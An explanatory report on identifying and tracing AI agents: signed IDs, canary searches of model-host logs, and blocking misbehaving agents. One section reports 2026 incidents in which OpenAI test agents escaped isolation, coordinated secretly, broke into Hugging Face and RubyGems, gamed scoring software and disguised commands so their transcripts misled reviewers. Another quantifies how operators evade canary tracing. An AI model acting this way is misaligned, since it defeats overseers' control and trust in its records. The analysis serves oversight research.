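Supporters of the Stop Rogue AI Act favor open standards. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, argues that such standards would keep the web open to "innovators of every size", and Infoblox, a network security company, wants them built on the existing domain name system. Open standards would help small developers because no single company could charge for using them. Both companies would also benefit commercially if agents relied on domain names. However, an open standard only determines how a website reads an ID, so the website could still reject the agent.

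Blycha and colleagues propose a more closed system, in which an independent legal registry links every agent to a responsible person or company and organisations admit only registered agents. They argue that today's technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. This is a good argument for requiring registration before an agent signs a contract or moves money. It is much weaker for an agent that reads a public page, because there is usually little to be responsible for.

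Small developers may lose access even if IDs aren't required. A website that can't distinguish a student's agent from an abusive scraper may block both, and a cheap, widely accepted ID would give the student a way in. But this depends on websites continuing to treat IDs as an advantage rather than a condition of entry. The hotel that allows five requests a minute without an ID could later reduce the limit to zero, and the American bills wouldn't prevent this.

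## Tracing an incident to its source

An investigation into harm done by an agent has five steps, which the table applies to the flood of requests at the Lisbon hotel.

| Step | What happens | What an ID contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the harm | The hotel's staff see that the booking service is slow and find the surge in their logs | Almost nothing |
| Find the company behind the agent | The hotel works out that the requests came from the travel company | A verified name, available at once |
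| Find the session | The travel company picks out the faulty sub-agent from everything it was running at the time | The instance code `c02`, which the company can look up |
| Find the user or team | The company checks who started the session | A way into the register, though the company may refuse to share the name without a court order |
| Establish the cause | Engineers study the sub-agent's instructions, the pages it read and the actions it took | The right logs to start with |

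Finding the company and the session is slow today because nobody has all the evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and proposes a way to trace agents that show no ID. The victim sees the requests and the accounts behind them, but not which model host or session produced them. The host has detailed logs for each account, but it can't quickly use an outside complaint to find one session among the many that were running.

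Chan and colleagues describe a phone scam in which a user's agent starts sub-agents with several deployers and tells each one to call victims. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with its record of the call. When victims complain, the police can contact the right deployers directly and follow the parent links back to the first agent and its user, although they may need a warrant to read the deployers' logs. The police could trace IP addresses instead, so the researchers claim only that the IDs could save time.

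Saving time matters more when there are many cases. Chocron and colleagues argue that existing methods can solve individual incidents, but each incident requires a separate investigation across several organisations. Suppose a police unit has 2,000 working hours a year. It could trace 50 scams at 40 hours each, or 500 if IDs cut the time to four hours each. But a scammer can avoid being traced this way by choosing a deployer that doesn't issue IDs, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

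Three incidents from 2026 are a harder test for IDs. All of them involved OpenAI's agents, which did things that nobody had authorised.

| Incident | When the agents acted | When the victim or the public learned of OpenAI's role | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | Mainly 11–12 May | 11 September | Four months |
| Medicare files in Australia | 18 June | 10 September | 12 weeks |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | One week |

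### How OpenAI discovered its role at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards and tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. The agents got out through an internal server that supplied them with software packages, and some broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the following dates.

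| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Staff trace it to a cybersecurity test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the package server. It takes the server offline and revokes their credentials |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
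| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents that are attacking its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

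At first, OpenAI saw no connection between the alert of 19 July and the attack on Hugging Face. Then its investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two because an attacker had taken them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

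Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs these events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. He dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI's report does. By then, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose they were.

### Would an ID have helped Hugging Face?

These agents would probably not have carried an ID. The schemes described so far are for agents that deal with outsiders, and OpenAI never intended these agents to contact any. OpenAI could have attached IDs anyway, but only at a point the agents couldn't control. The package server would have been a poor choice because the agents took it over.

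Even then, Hugging Face might not have seen the ID. The agents sent some of their traffic through other companies' services, including someone else's application on the cloud platform Modal. An ID added as the traffic left OpenAI's network would have reached that application, which would not necessarily have passed it on. The agents also used login credentials that belonged to real Hugging Face users and were already exposed online.

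Hugging Face did find some evidence of OpenAI's involvement when its investigation turned up the server name. But the name alone could also have meant that the attacker had broken into OpenAI. A signed ID would have been a stronger lead and would have shown Hugging Face whom to call.

If Hugging Face had found such an ID on 11 July and called OpenAI the same day, OpenAI could have stopped the test about two days before the attack ended. But the agents took less than 13 hours to go from their first foothold to administrator-level access, so the call might still have come too late to prevent the worst of the break-in. If Hugging Face had found the ID only while reviewing its logs after the attack, the ID would have spared the company up to a week of uncertainty.

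An ID would not have reduced the delays inside OpenAI. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, staff already knew which test was causing the suspicious activity, which is the information an ID is supposed to provide, but they let the test continue. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

### What the internal records revealed

Once investigators knew that OpenAI was responsible, they could use its records to study individual agents. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits that study risks from AI, spent six days at the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found.

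The researchers worked mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that the agents had secretly set up, and from about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. The researchers concluded that about 1,200 of them used the board and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face could hardly have produced these figures from its own logs, because the agents shared stolen credentials and several could act through one account. OpenAI could tell the agents apart because it had a transcript of each run. Instance IDs are meant to let outsiders tell agents apart too.

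The names agents chose for themselves were much less reliable. The agent that started the main message board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. A later agent with the same task chose a similar name and became its designated successor. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. A code issued by OpenAI's test software would have prevented this confusion.

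Parent links would have missed much of how the agents organised themselves. The successor sent hundreds of assignments to agents it had not started, and many of those agents passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, the researchers found that nine had received work that originated with the successor. The agents came from OpenAI's test runs, so parent links would have led back to those runs and not to the agent giving instructions. Investigators needed the messages to see which agents had influenced others.

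About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated were also partly false, because agents had disguised small parts of their activity by running a different command from the one they appeared to run. An ID would correctly identify the agent behind such a transcript, but the reader could still be wrong about what the agent did. The model host's log of each call is harder for an agent to alter, but Chocron and colleagues note that a host normally sees only the model's inputs and outputs, not what the agent then does elsewhere.

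The figures for the attack are estimates. The records left out a small part of the agents' activity, and there was so much data that the researchers relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, but Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

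The records were most useful for establishing the cause, which a complete set of IDs would not have revealed. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to trick the software that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the answers they needed, but they believed the scoring software would check how they had obtained them. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

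OpenAI's package server was less informative than the transcripts. Many research workloads logged in to it with the same credential, so a login alone could not show which agent had made a request. After the outage in July, OpenAI stopped giving that credential to new workloads. According to Willison's timeline, the agents then communicated through a part of the server that required no login. A company that wants to trace its own agents therefore needs to give each one a separate credential and check it everywhere.

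### Four months to trace the RubyGems attack

RubyGems is a public collection of software packages for the Ruby programming language. On 12 May, a member of its security team announced a "major malicious attack" involving hundreds of packages. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* described it as an attack on the platform's engineers and staff.

The Hacker News' *GemStuffer Abuses 150+ RubyGems to Exfiltrate Scraped U.K. Council Portal Data* (2026) reported that other researchers had noticed many of the packages copying pages from British councils' websites and storing the results on RubyGems. According to the security company Socket, the packages did not appear designed to infect many developers' computers.

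On 11 September, a research group called the Nightingale Collective attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* summarises the evidence. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their name or listed it as their author. The agents also retrieved files in the same way as a group of agents that had taken over a German wiki, and some of the files were the same.

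In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) finds the resemblance to the wiki agents most convincing, because OpenAI had already confirmed that those agents were its own. RubyGems could see the "oai" labels from the start, but they were weak evidence because anyone can type "oai" into an author field. With a signed ID, RubyGems could have checked the link to OpenAI.

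OpenAI has confirmed only part of the researchers' account. Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey report in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* that the company acknowledged its agents had used RubyGems to access the internet. OpenAI said the agents were carrying out "benign tasks" and retrieving public information.

The researchers made the more serious allegation, that agents tried to steal users' login keys. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* wrongly credits their report to RubyGems, but it quotes what they say the RubyGems team told them. By their account, the team agreed that the method could have worked under certain conditions but found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The researchers could not completely rule out a theft.

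OpenAI is looking into the incident as part of a review of agents in training and evaluation, so these agents were probably internal too. They would have had an ID only if OpenAI's network had added one to their traffic. RubyGems could then have seen it when the agents opened accounts or uploaded packages, if they connected directly. The councils could not have seen it, because the agents got the servers of RubyDoc.info, a documentation site, to fetch the councils' pages, so the visits would have appeared to come from RubyDoc.info.

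An ID could have saved more time in this incident than in the other two. With one, RubyGems could have contacted OpenAI on 12 May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. An early call might also have stopped the agents from publishing more packages. Punto Informatico's *Agenti di OpenAI hanno attaccato RubyGems a maggio* reports that they published another 88 by 18 June, after RubyGems had started accepting new users again.

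It is less clear that a call from RubyGems would have prevented the later attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's report says that around 26 May, an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. That warning did not stop the agents from attacking in July.

If RubyGems had looked for an ID only in September, OpenAI would have needed four-month-old records to identify the agent. Chan and colleagues leave open how long an ID should remain available after an instance ends. They mention storage costs and the fixed periods for which financial institutions must keep records.

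### Twelve weeks before Australia heard

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September.

As in the other cases, an agent that was exceeding its permissions couldn't be relied on to identify itself. If OpenAI's network had added an ID and the agent had connected directly, the ID could have been in the Medicare system's logs on the first day. But somebody would still have needed a reason to check them. An agent that opens files it shouldn't may cause no disruption for staff to notice, unlike a flood of requests that slows a hotel's booking service.

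How much of the 12 weeks an ID could have saved also depends on when OpenAI found out. If it didn't know until September, it needed a better record of where its agents had been. If it knew earlier, it could have told the government sooner without any ID. An ID that the government could read itself would have helped in either case, because the government would not have had to wait for OpenAI.

### IDs that an agent can't remove

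In all three incidents, an ID could have worked only if something outside the agent had attached it. One option is a *gateway*, a machine through which all of a company's outgoing agent traffic has to pass. It could work as follows:

1. The company gives each run an instance code when it starts.
2. The gateway recognises the run by its network connection, and not by anything the agent writes.
3. The gateway logs the code, the time and the destination.
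4. It signs the request with a key that the agent cannot access, and sends it on.

The agent could not remove the ID or replace it with another agent's unless it broke into or bypassed the gateway. But most web traffic is encrypted, and the gateway would have to decrypt a request before adding a field to it. The gateway would then have access to passwords and private data, which would make it an attractive target.

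Signing traffic at a gateway like this would not have solved the main problem in July. OpenAI wanted to keep those agents off the internet, and a gateway that could reliably sign their traffic could have blocked it instead. Signing is more useful for agents that are allowed online and then misuse that access.

OpenAI's report describes an example from 26 May, when some agents went online through a system the company provided. They found six Hugging Face users' publicly exposed login tokens and used them to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in.

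Hugging Face's account records would have pointed to the users whose tokens the agents had found. A signature from OpenAI's web-access system would have contradicted those records and could have cleared the users. Chan and colleagues warn that identity evidence can lead to accusations against innocent people, but an ID from an independent source can reveal when other identity evidence points to the wrong person.

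The gateway's log could be useful even if no website checked the signatures. Whenever a service reported an attack, the company could search the log for connections to that service. On 17 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data, such a search might have shown that OpenAI's own agents had connected to Hugging Face. The search would have missed any traffic that went around the gateway or through another company's service.

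### When the company doesn't tell the victim

The researchers understand from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI never told RubyGems that OpenAI's agents were responsible for the attack. Willison offers two explanations. OpenAI may have been unable to find the attack in its logs, even after learning about the other incidents, or it may have known and decided not to contact RubyGems.

Better internal records would help in the first case but not in the second, because the company would still control what the victim learned. A signed ID would let the victim identify the company without its cooperation, which gives a company a reason not to sign traffic from its internal tests unless a law or contract requires it to.

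Governments can demand records that a company has not volunteered. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced that the state had served OpenAI with a subpoena on 1 October, as part of its investigation into incidents involving the company and its models. It was already known whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. The state wanted more information about the company's security incidents and risks, which an agent ID could not have supplied.

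In November, California sued OpenAI. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which cites NBC News, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had made only 27 of them public. Some of the undisclosed incidents may not have affected anyone outside the company. If any did, the people affected may still not know that OpenAI was involved, and without an agent ID in their logs, they would have to find out from the company, researchers or the court case.

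## Tracing an agent that shows no ID

An agent without an ID may still leave a record with the company that hosts its model. Each time the Lisbon sub-agent decides what to do next, it sends the model the text it has just read, and the host logs that text under a customer's account. The hotel can't see those logs, and its complaint contains nothing the host could search for. Chocron and colleagues therefore propose planting a recognisable signal, which they call a *canary*, in something the agent will read, and then asking the host to search for it.

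### From the hotel's page to the host's logs

The hotel could not order such a search itself. The proposal gives that power to an authorised body, such as the police, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure provider, which acts for the victim. If the Lisbon sub-agent had no ID, the search could go like this:

1. The authority plants a canary where the agent will read it. In this case, the hotel's availability page offers a room called "Andorinha 7T4Q".
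2. It notes when the agent reads the page, say 14:32:05, and allows some time on either side for delays and inaccurate clocks.
3. It sends the canary and the time window to every participating model host.
4. Each host searches the sessions that were active in that window and ranks the matches. The AI firm finds the room's name in a session on the travel company's account.
5. The AI firm warns the travel company, limits or suspends its account, or gives the details to investigators who have the legal right to them.

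The search ends at an account, which here belongs to the travel company, not the customer. The company would have to match the host's session to its own records to find out which customer the sub-agent was working for.

Planting a canary is easy if the agent accepts messages, as a chatbot or an automated phone scammer does. If the agent chooses its own contacts, the authority has to predict where it will go next, plant canaries there, and record when the agent reads them. An agent that keeps returning to one hotel is much more predictable than one that picks a different small hotel each time. If the authority guesses wrong, it misses the agent but doesn't implicate anyone else.

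The authority may not always need to plant a canary. Chocron and colleagues also accept any text the agent has read, if it is long enough and no other session in the window contains it. A hotel that put a random reference number in every response and logged it would therefore have canaries in place before anything went wrong.

### Exact text and meaning

The room name is an exact-text canary (Chocron and colleagues call it *lexical*). The host can find it with an ordinary text search, and a long random code is very unlikely to appear in an unrelated session. But the code has to reach the model unchanged. Speech recognition may mishear it, a browsing tool may strip it out, and an agent with a long history may replace old messages with a summary. An operator who wants to avoid being traced can also reword everything before the model sees it.

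For operators like that, the researchers use *semantic* canaries, which carry a signal through meaning, style or structure. In a phone call, the signal could be the caller's mood or a habit of speech. On a web page, it could be a resemblance to a charity's page. Rewording usually leaves such properties in place.

A property such as a caller's anger is too common to identify anyone on its own. The authority therefore draws several properties at random from a long list and keeps its selection secret. If the authority plants *k* of these signals, the host reports any session in which it detects at least *m* of them. With five signals and a threshold of three, a session still matches if rewording destroys two. A threshold of five would miss the session if even one signal were lost, while a threshold of one would match many unrelated sessions.

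To build the list, the researchers had a language model propose properties and then estimated how often each occurred in 500 ordinary examples. They dropped the rarest properties, which an operator might notice, and the most common, which reveal little. They also chose properties that the agent needs for its task, so removing them should make it perform somewhat worse.

The method is meant to work even if the operator knows the whole list of properties. Suppose the list has 30, and the authority plants five and requires three of those for a match. An operator who could perfectly suppress any 15 of the 30 would escape half the time. To be certain of escaping, the operator would have to suppress 28.

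### What the experiments found

Chocron and colleagues tested the method in three settings, using their own data and test services instead of a real host's logs.

- **Conversations:** a language model wrote 200,000 synthetic chats of 12 turns each, and the researchers had signals from a list of 30 worked into the user's messages.
- **Web pages:** they planted signals from a list of 28 in pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked pages.
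- **Cyber sessions:** an agent tried to solve 15 hacking exercises by finding a hidden code in a web application. The pages it read contained signals from the same list of 28.

Exact-text canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to remove them. The search found every code planted in the conversations and the hacking exercises. On web pages, it depended on whether the agent's page-reading software kept the code. Most software kept the visible codes, but some codes were lost when a language model extracted the content.

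The next table gives results for semantic canaries with five planted signals. In "general rewording", the operator rephrased everything without knowing the list. In "targeted rewriting", the operator knew the list and replaced any listed property it noticed. A false match is an unmarked session that the host would wrongly report.

| Setting | Signals required | Found, no evasion | Found, general rewording | Found, targeted rewriting | False matches |
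|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Cyber sessions | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Web pages resisted rewriting because they repeat their purpose in menus, headings and body text, but a chat message may show a property only once. This is a serious weakness because chat and phone scams are among the most obvious uses for the method.

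Planting more signals helps. In one test with nine signals, the host still found 84.7% of conversations after targeted rewriting. But the rate depends heavily on how many signals the host requires for a match. In a fuller set of results, it found 92% when it required two of the nine and only 47% when it required four. The setting with the fewest false matches required six, so an operator who knew the list of signals would probably evade detection at that setting more often than not.

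The better figures also warrant caution. The marked web pages and cyber sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, and the researchers did not compare texts of equal length, so some of the apparent success may come from having more text to search for signals. If so, long but innocent sessions could produce more false matches than the table shows. The false-match rate for cyber sessions is also based on only 150 sessions, so one more or one fewer false match would change it by about 0.7 percentage points.

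### What evasion costs the agent

An operator who filters an agent's input may damage information the agent needs. Without a filter, the hacking agent solved 46% of its exercises. A general privacy filter reduced this to 27%, and a filter that looked for exact-text canaries reduced it to 9%.

Targeted rewriting of semantic canaries also hurt the agent's performance. It cut the solve rate from 39% to 17% with six planted signals and from 31% to 9% with seven. In conversations with nine signals, it more than doubled the length of messages and removed 28% of names and 27% of numbers. A scammer's agent will be less convincing if it loses the victim's name or the amount it asked for.

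These performance losses come from tests with different numbers of signals from those in the table, so nobody knows how much performance the operator gave up to push recovery in conversations down to 19.2%. The solve rates are also noisy. Without evasion, the agent solved 50% of exercises with three planted signals and 21% with five. Small models did the rewriting, and a better one might reduce performance less. The experiments give good evidence that evasion makes the agent perform worse, but only a rough idea of how much.

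The operator could instead discard any input that might be marked. Because the selection is secret, the operator would have to discard everything that shows enough properties from the whole list. In the tests, this would have removed 84.0% of ordinary conversations, 45.9% of web pages and 42.7% of cyber sessions. That would ruin a customer service agent, but a spammer who can contact a million people for almost nothing might accept that loss.

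### How many innocent sessions would match

A false-match rate of 1.5% can still produce many false matches, because a popular host may have thousands of sessions active at once. If the time window contains the conversation the authority is looking for and 10,000 unrelated ones, about 150 of the unrelated ones would match by mistake.

| Signals required | Chance of finding the right session | False-match rate | Expected false candidates | Chance that a given candidate is the right one |
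|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 150 | About 0.6% |
| 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.2% | 20 | About 4% |

With the stricter rule, about 96% of the candidates would still be innocent, and there is a one-in-five chance that the right session would not be among them. A match is a reason to look further, but it is far too weak to justify an accusation. A host that suspended every matching account would cut off 20 innocent customers and might miss the agent.

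Narrowing the window from 10,000 conversations to 500 would reduce the stricter rule's false candidates to about one. The authority could also plant a second, newly drawn set of signals and look for sessions that match both sets. If false matches were independent, this would almost eliminate them, though it would find the right session only about 62% of the time. False matches are probably not independent, because a long, rambling conversation is likely to match many different sets.

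A correct match can still lead to an innocent person. Someone who receives a suspicious message may paste it into their own chatbot to ask whether it is a scam, and their session would then contain the same canaries as the scammer's. Anyone who read the session would see the mistake, but the host would first have to let somebody read that person's conversation.

Chocron and colleagues want hosts to choose a threshold that suits the consequences of a mistake and to review matches before they act. A host could reasonably send a warning on much weaker evidence than it would need to suspend an account, and a prosecutor would need far stronger evidence than a host would need for either action.

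### What the host has to keep and agree to

The search depends on the host's logs. According to *Your data*, OpenAI by default keeps logs that may contain prompts and responses for up to 30 days, and it can exclude this content from the logs for approved customers. If a request arrived after four months, the delay in the RubyGems case, the host would normally find nothing.

The host must also be willing to search. OpenAI (2026) requires government requests to identify the user's account unambiguously, which a canary request can't do because its purpose is to find the account. OpenAI also usually tells users about a request before disclosing their data, unless the law forbids it, whereas the canary protocol depends on keeping the operator unaware. Governments can, however, ask OpenAI to preserve data for 90 days, with one 90-day extension.

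OpenAI has nevertheless carried out a similar search. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes an American investigation into websites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The suspected administrator told an undercover agent about some of his ChatGPT prompts and the replies. Investigators obtained a warrant for the account behind them, and OpenAI apparently complied. The text served the same purpose as an exact-text canary, although nobody had planted it. Pfefferkorn considers a false match highly unlikely because the request specified a particular prompt and two long replies.

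A search for semantic canaries would be much broader and would resemble the "reverse" warrants that worry privacy lawyers. These start from a place or a search term instead of a suspect, so they can expose many innocent people. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain someone's location history from a company (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*, 2026). It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant in that case was reasonable.

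*Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that American investigators already need a warrant for prompts and responses, and urges AI companies to resist overbroad requests. Warrants for data on everyone near a given place once made up more than a quarter of the warrants Google received in the US. Google then changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. A model host that received too many canary requests might change how it stores its logs for the same reason.

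Some agents can't be traced even if every host cooperates. If a user runs the model on their own computer, no host has a log of the agent's activity. An agent that stops before the authority can plant anything is also untraceable, unless it has already read some unique text. The Lisbon fault might be untraceable too, because the room name would never reach the AI firm if the sub-agent's ordinary code were repeating the request without calling the model.

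But many serious attackers use hosted models. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in a spying campaign against about 30 targets.

### Why watermarks and fingerprints don't find the account

A watermark is a hidden pattern that someone adds to an AI's output, whereas a fingerprint is a pattern that the output or behaviour already has. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) uses fingerprints to identify which of several registered models is running a coding agent. The hotel might use the same approach to learn that its visitor used the AI firm's model, but many companies have accounts for that model.

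Ordinary text watermarks have the same limitation, and the hotel may not even receive the text. *AgentMark* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes a sentence about Alice bookmarking a post. The service receives only the bookmark, not the words that carried the watermark.

Some newer watermarks can carry an agent's identity, so Chocron and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a watermark can at best show which model produced a text. *AgentMark* hides an identifying code in the choices an agent makes while planning. In *Is This Your Agent?*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) hide one in the short statements an agent writes before it uses a tool. They train the agent to phrase these statements in two subtly different ways, and the order of the two phrasings in each pair of statements stands for a 0 or a 1.

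In tests, the decoder read 98.5% of the watermark's bits correctly, and 95.2% when someone had tried to disrupt it. A 32-bit code would need 64 statements, more than a short-lived sub-agent might write. If errors were independent and the code had no error correction, the decoder would get all 32 bits right about 62% of the time without disruption and 21% with it.

The main obstacle is that tracing an agent by its watermark requires cooperation. The agent's owner must install the watermark, so the method is little use against an agent that nobody wants to claim. Whoever reads the watermark also needs the agent's internal statements, which the hotel never sees. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (2026) describes such marks as a way for owners to prove that an agent is theirs and to deter unauthorised copying.

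### Carried IDs compared with canaries

| | Carried ID | Canary search |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Agents whose deployer or user attaches an ID, whichever model they use | Agents on a cooperating host's model, whether or not their operator agrees |
| Privacy | Services can log the ID on every visit | Services receive no ID, but the host keeps logs and searches strangers' sessions |
| Speed | Available with the first request | Available after the agent has read a canary and the hosts have searched |
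| Certainty | A valid signature shows whose key signed the request | An exact code gives near certainty, while semantic canaries give a list of candidates |

The best argument for canaries is that they can cover agents whose users don't cooperate. A scammer can leave out an ID but can't stop the model's host from logging the scammer's calls. Carried IDs can cover agents that run on their users' own computers, but only if the users cooperate.

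For agents that cooperate, IDs can give a much fuller record than a canary, which links an agent to an account only through the particular content in which someone planted it. IETF's *AGTP-IDENTIFIERS* (2026), a draft and not a standard, describes a chain of identifiers that would link every action an agent takes back to its origin.

Canaries are better for most users' privacy most of the time, because ordinary agents don't have to identify themselves to every website. The advantage depends on how often authorities search. One exact-text search of a two-minute window exposes almost nobody's conversations to review, but thousands of semantic searches could expose those of many innocent people.

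IDs are faster because the hotel could read one before answering the first request and call the travel company straight away. The computer search for a canary may be quick, but the hotel would first have to persuade an authority to act, and the authority might then need a warrant. In an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face, these steps could easily take too long.

The two methods also fail in different ways. A stolen key can make a carried ID point to the wrong company, and a semantic canary can match an unrelated party by chance. If a request carried the travel company's signature and an exact-text canary led to the travel company's account, the hotel would have two largely independent reasons to think it had found the right company. If the signature and the canary pointed to different companies, investigators would know to check for a stolen key before accusing either company.

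## Blocking one agent without blocking the rest

When an agent's requests strain a service, the agent needs to be stopped long before anyone finishes investigating it. Chan and colleagues describe such a case, which they credit to Jonathan Zittrain. A user runs an agent that constantly looks for things to recommend, such as films and products, and shows its ID to every search engine, shop and discussion forum it visits. The agent then malfunctions, perhaps by chance or because of prompt injection, and the user doesn't notice that it has begun to post spam, overload services and attack other agents.

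With IDs, the response could go as follows:

1. A forum flags the agent, refuses further requests that carry its ID and reports the ID to the deployer.
2. A shop and a search engine do the same, without knowing about the forum.
3. The deployer sees that all three reports name one instance and investigates it.
4. The deployer stops the instance and tells the user.
5. The deployer revokes the ID, which means declaring it invalid, and publishes the revocation.
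6. Services that the agent never reached refuse the ID if anyone presents it.

The paper's scenario covers the first four steps. The last two protect other services if the deployer hasn't fully stopped the agent or someone has copied its ID.

Today, the forum could more simply revoke the agent's API key and perhaps block its IP address. That would protect the forum, but an API key belongs to a single service, so revoking it wouldn't stop the agent elsewhere or help the deployer connect the three complaints. The forum could also ask the user to switch the agent off, though someone running a dozen agents in the background may not read the message. Chan and colleagues therefore present IDs as a backup. They are unsure how much damage such disruption would do, and they accept that some deployers won't respond. If a deployer doesn't respond, the forum's own block still works, but every other service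 has to discover the problem for itself.

Blocking an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Any spam it posted on a forum stays there until someone deletes it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues treat rollbacks, which void or undo an agent's actions, as a separate tool.

### How long a revoked ID keeps working

A service can detect a revocation only when it next checks the agent's ID. In the system that He and colleagues describe, that check can happen on the agent's next call. A service that checks less often may keep accepting a revoked ID. If an agent keeps sending such a service 400 requests a minute after its deployer has revoked its ID, the service could accept 400 requests for every minute that passes before the next check.

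| When the service checks | Longest delay | Requests it could accept in that time |
|---|---|---|
| At every request | Almost none | Almost none |
| Every five minutes | Five minutes | 2,000 |
| Every hour | One hour | 24,000 |
| Once a day | One day | 576,000 |
| Only when the agent connects | Until the connection ends | No fixed limit |

If the revocation comes at a random moment between two checks, the average delay is half the longest one.

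A service that constantly checks for revoked IDs depends on the server that publishes the revocations. If that server goes down, the service has to either accept IDs that may have been revoked or turn away every agent. An attacker who could take the server down could then use a revoked ID at services that keep accepting IDs, and shut every agent out of services that don't.

Short-lived IDs let a deployer block one agent without requiring services to check a list of revoked IDs. The deployer could issue an ID that lasts ten minutes, keep renewing it while the agent behaves, and stop if the agent misbehaves. However, a fault in the renewal system could cut off well-behaved agents in the middle of a task.

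The time between checks is also only part of the delay. If the forum takes two hours to notice the spam and the deployer takes three more to read the report, it hardly matters whether other services check every minute or every five minutes.

The deployer must also be able to revoke one ID at a time. A company that signs all its agents' requests with a single key would disable every agent by withdrawing that key, so it needs a separate list of revoked instance codes. If it gives an agent a different code for each service, it has to revoke all of that agent's codes.

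### Choosing what to block

A deployer might run 1,000,000 instances for 50,000 users. Three of those users might run 600 instances between them, 200 of which are sending spam.

| What the service or deployer blocks | Instances stopped | Harmless instances stopped | What the offenders can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The misbehaving instances | 200 | 0 | Start 200 more from the same accounts |
| The three users | 600 | 400 | Open new accounts, or borrow someone else's |
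| The deployer | 1,000,000 | 999,800 | Move to another deployer, or run agents themselves |

Blocking the deployer stops almost 5,000 harmless instances for every harmful one and shuts out 49,997 users who did nothing wrong. A forum might still block the deployer for an hour to stay online, or threaten to block a deployer that ignores reports.

Whether to block the three users depends on why their agents misbehaved. If the users ordered the spam, their other 400 instances may soon send it too. But if an attacker hijacked the 200 spamming instances through a web page they all read, the users are victims, and a block would also deprive them of the other 400. If the cause was a bug in one version of the software, the deployer should withdraw that version without blocking the users.

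The first row also depends on the forum having found all 200 instances. If it has found only 150, blocking by instance leaves 50 running, while blocking by user stops those too.

A forum can block a user directly only if each agent's ID includes a code for that user, but the code would also let services link everything the user's agents do. Without it, the forum has to block the instances it sees and rely on the deployer to notice that they share an owner. The forum could reasonably start by blocking instances, leave the deployer to suspend a user once several of their agents offend, and restrict the deployer only if it fails to act.

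### How OpenAI blocks its customers' users

OpenAI already has a way to block a single user of another company's product. A company that builds on OpenAI's models can optionally attach a *safety identifier*, a string that stands for the person using the product, to each request. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises companies to scramble the username or email address with a one-way function so that OpenAI doesn't receive it. For visitors who haven't logged in, the company can send a session code instead.

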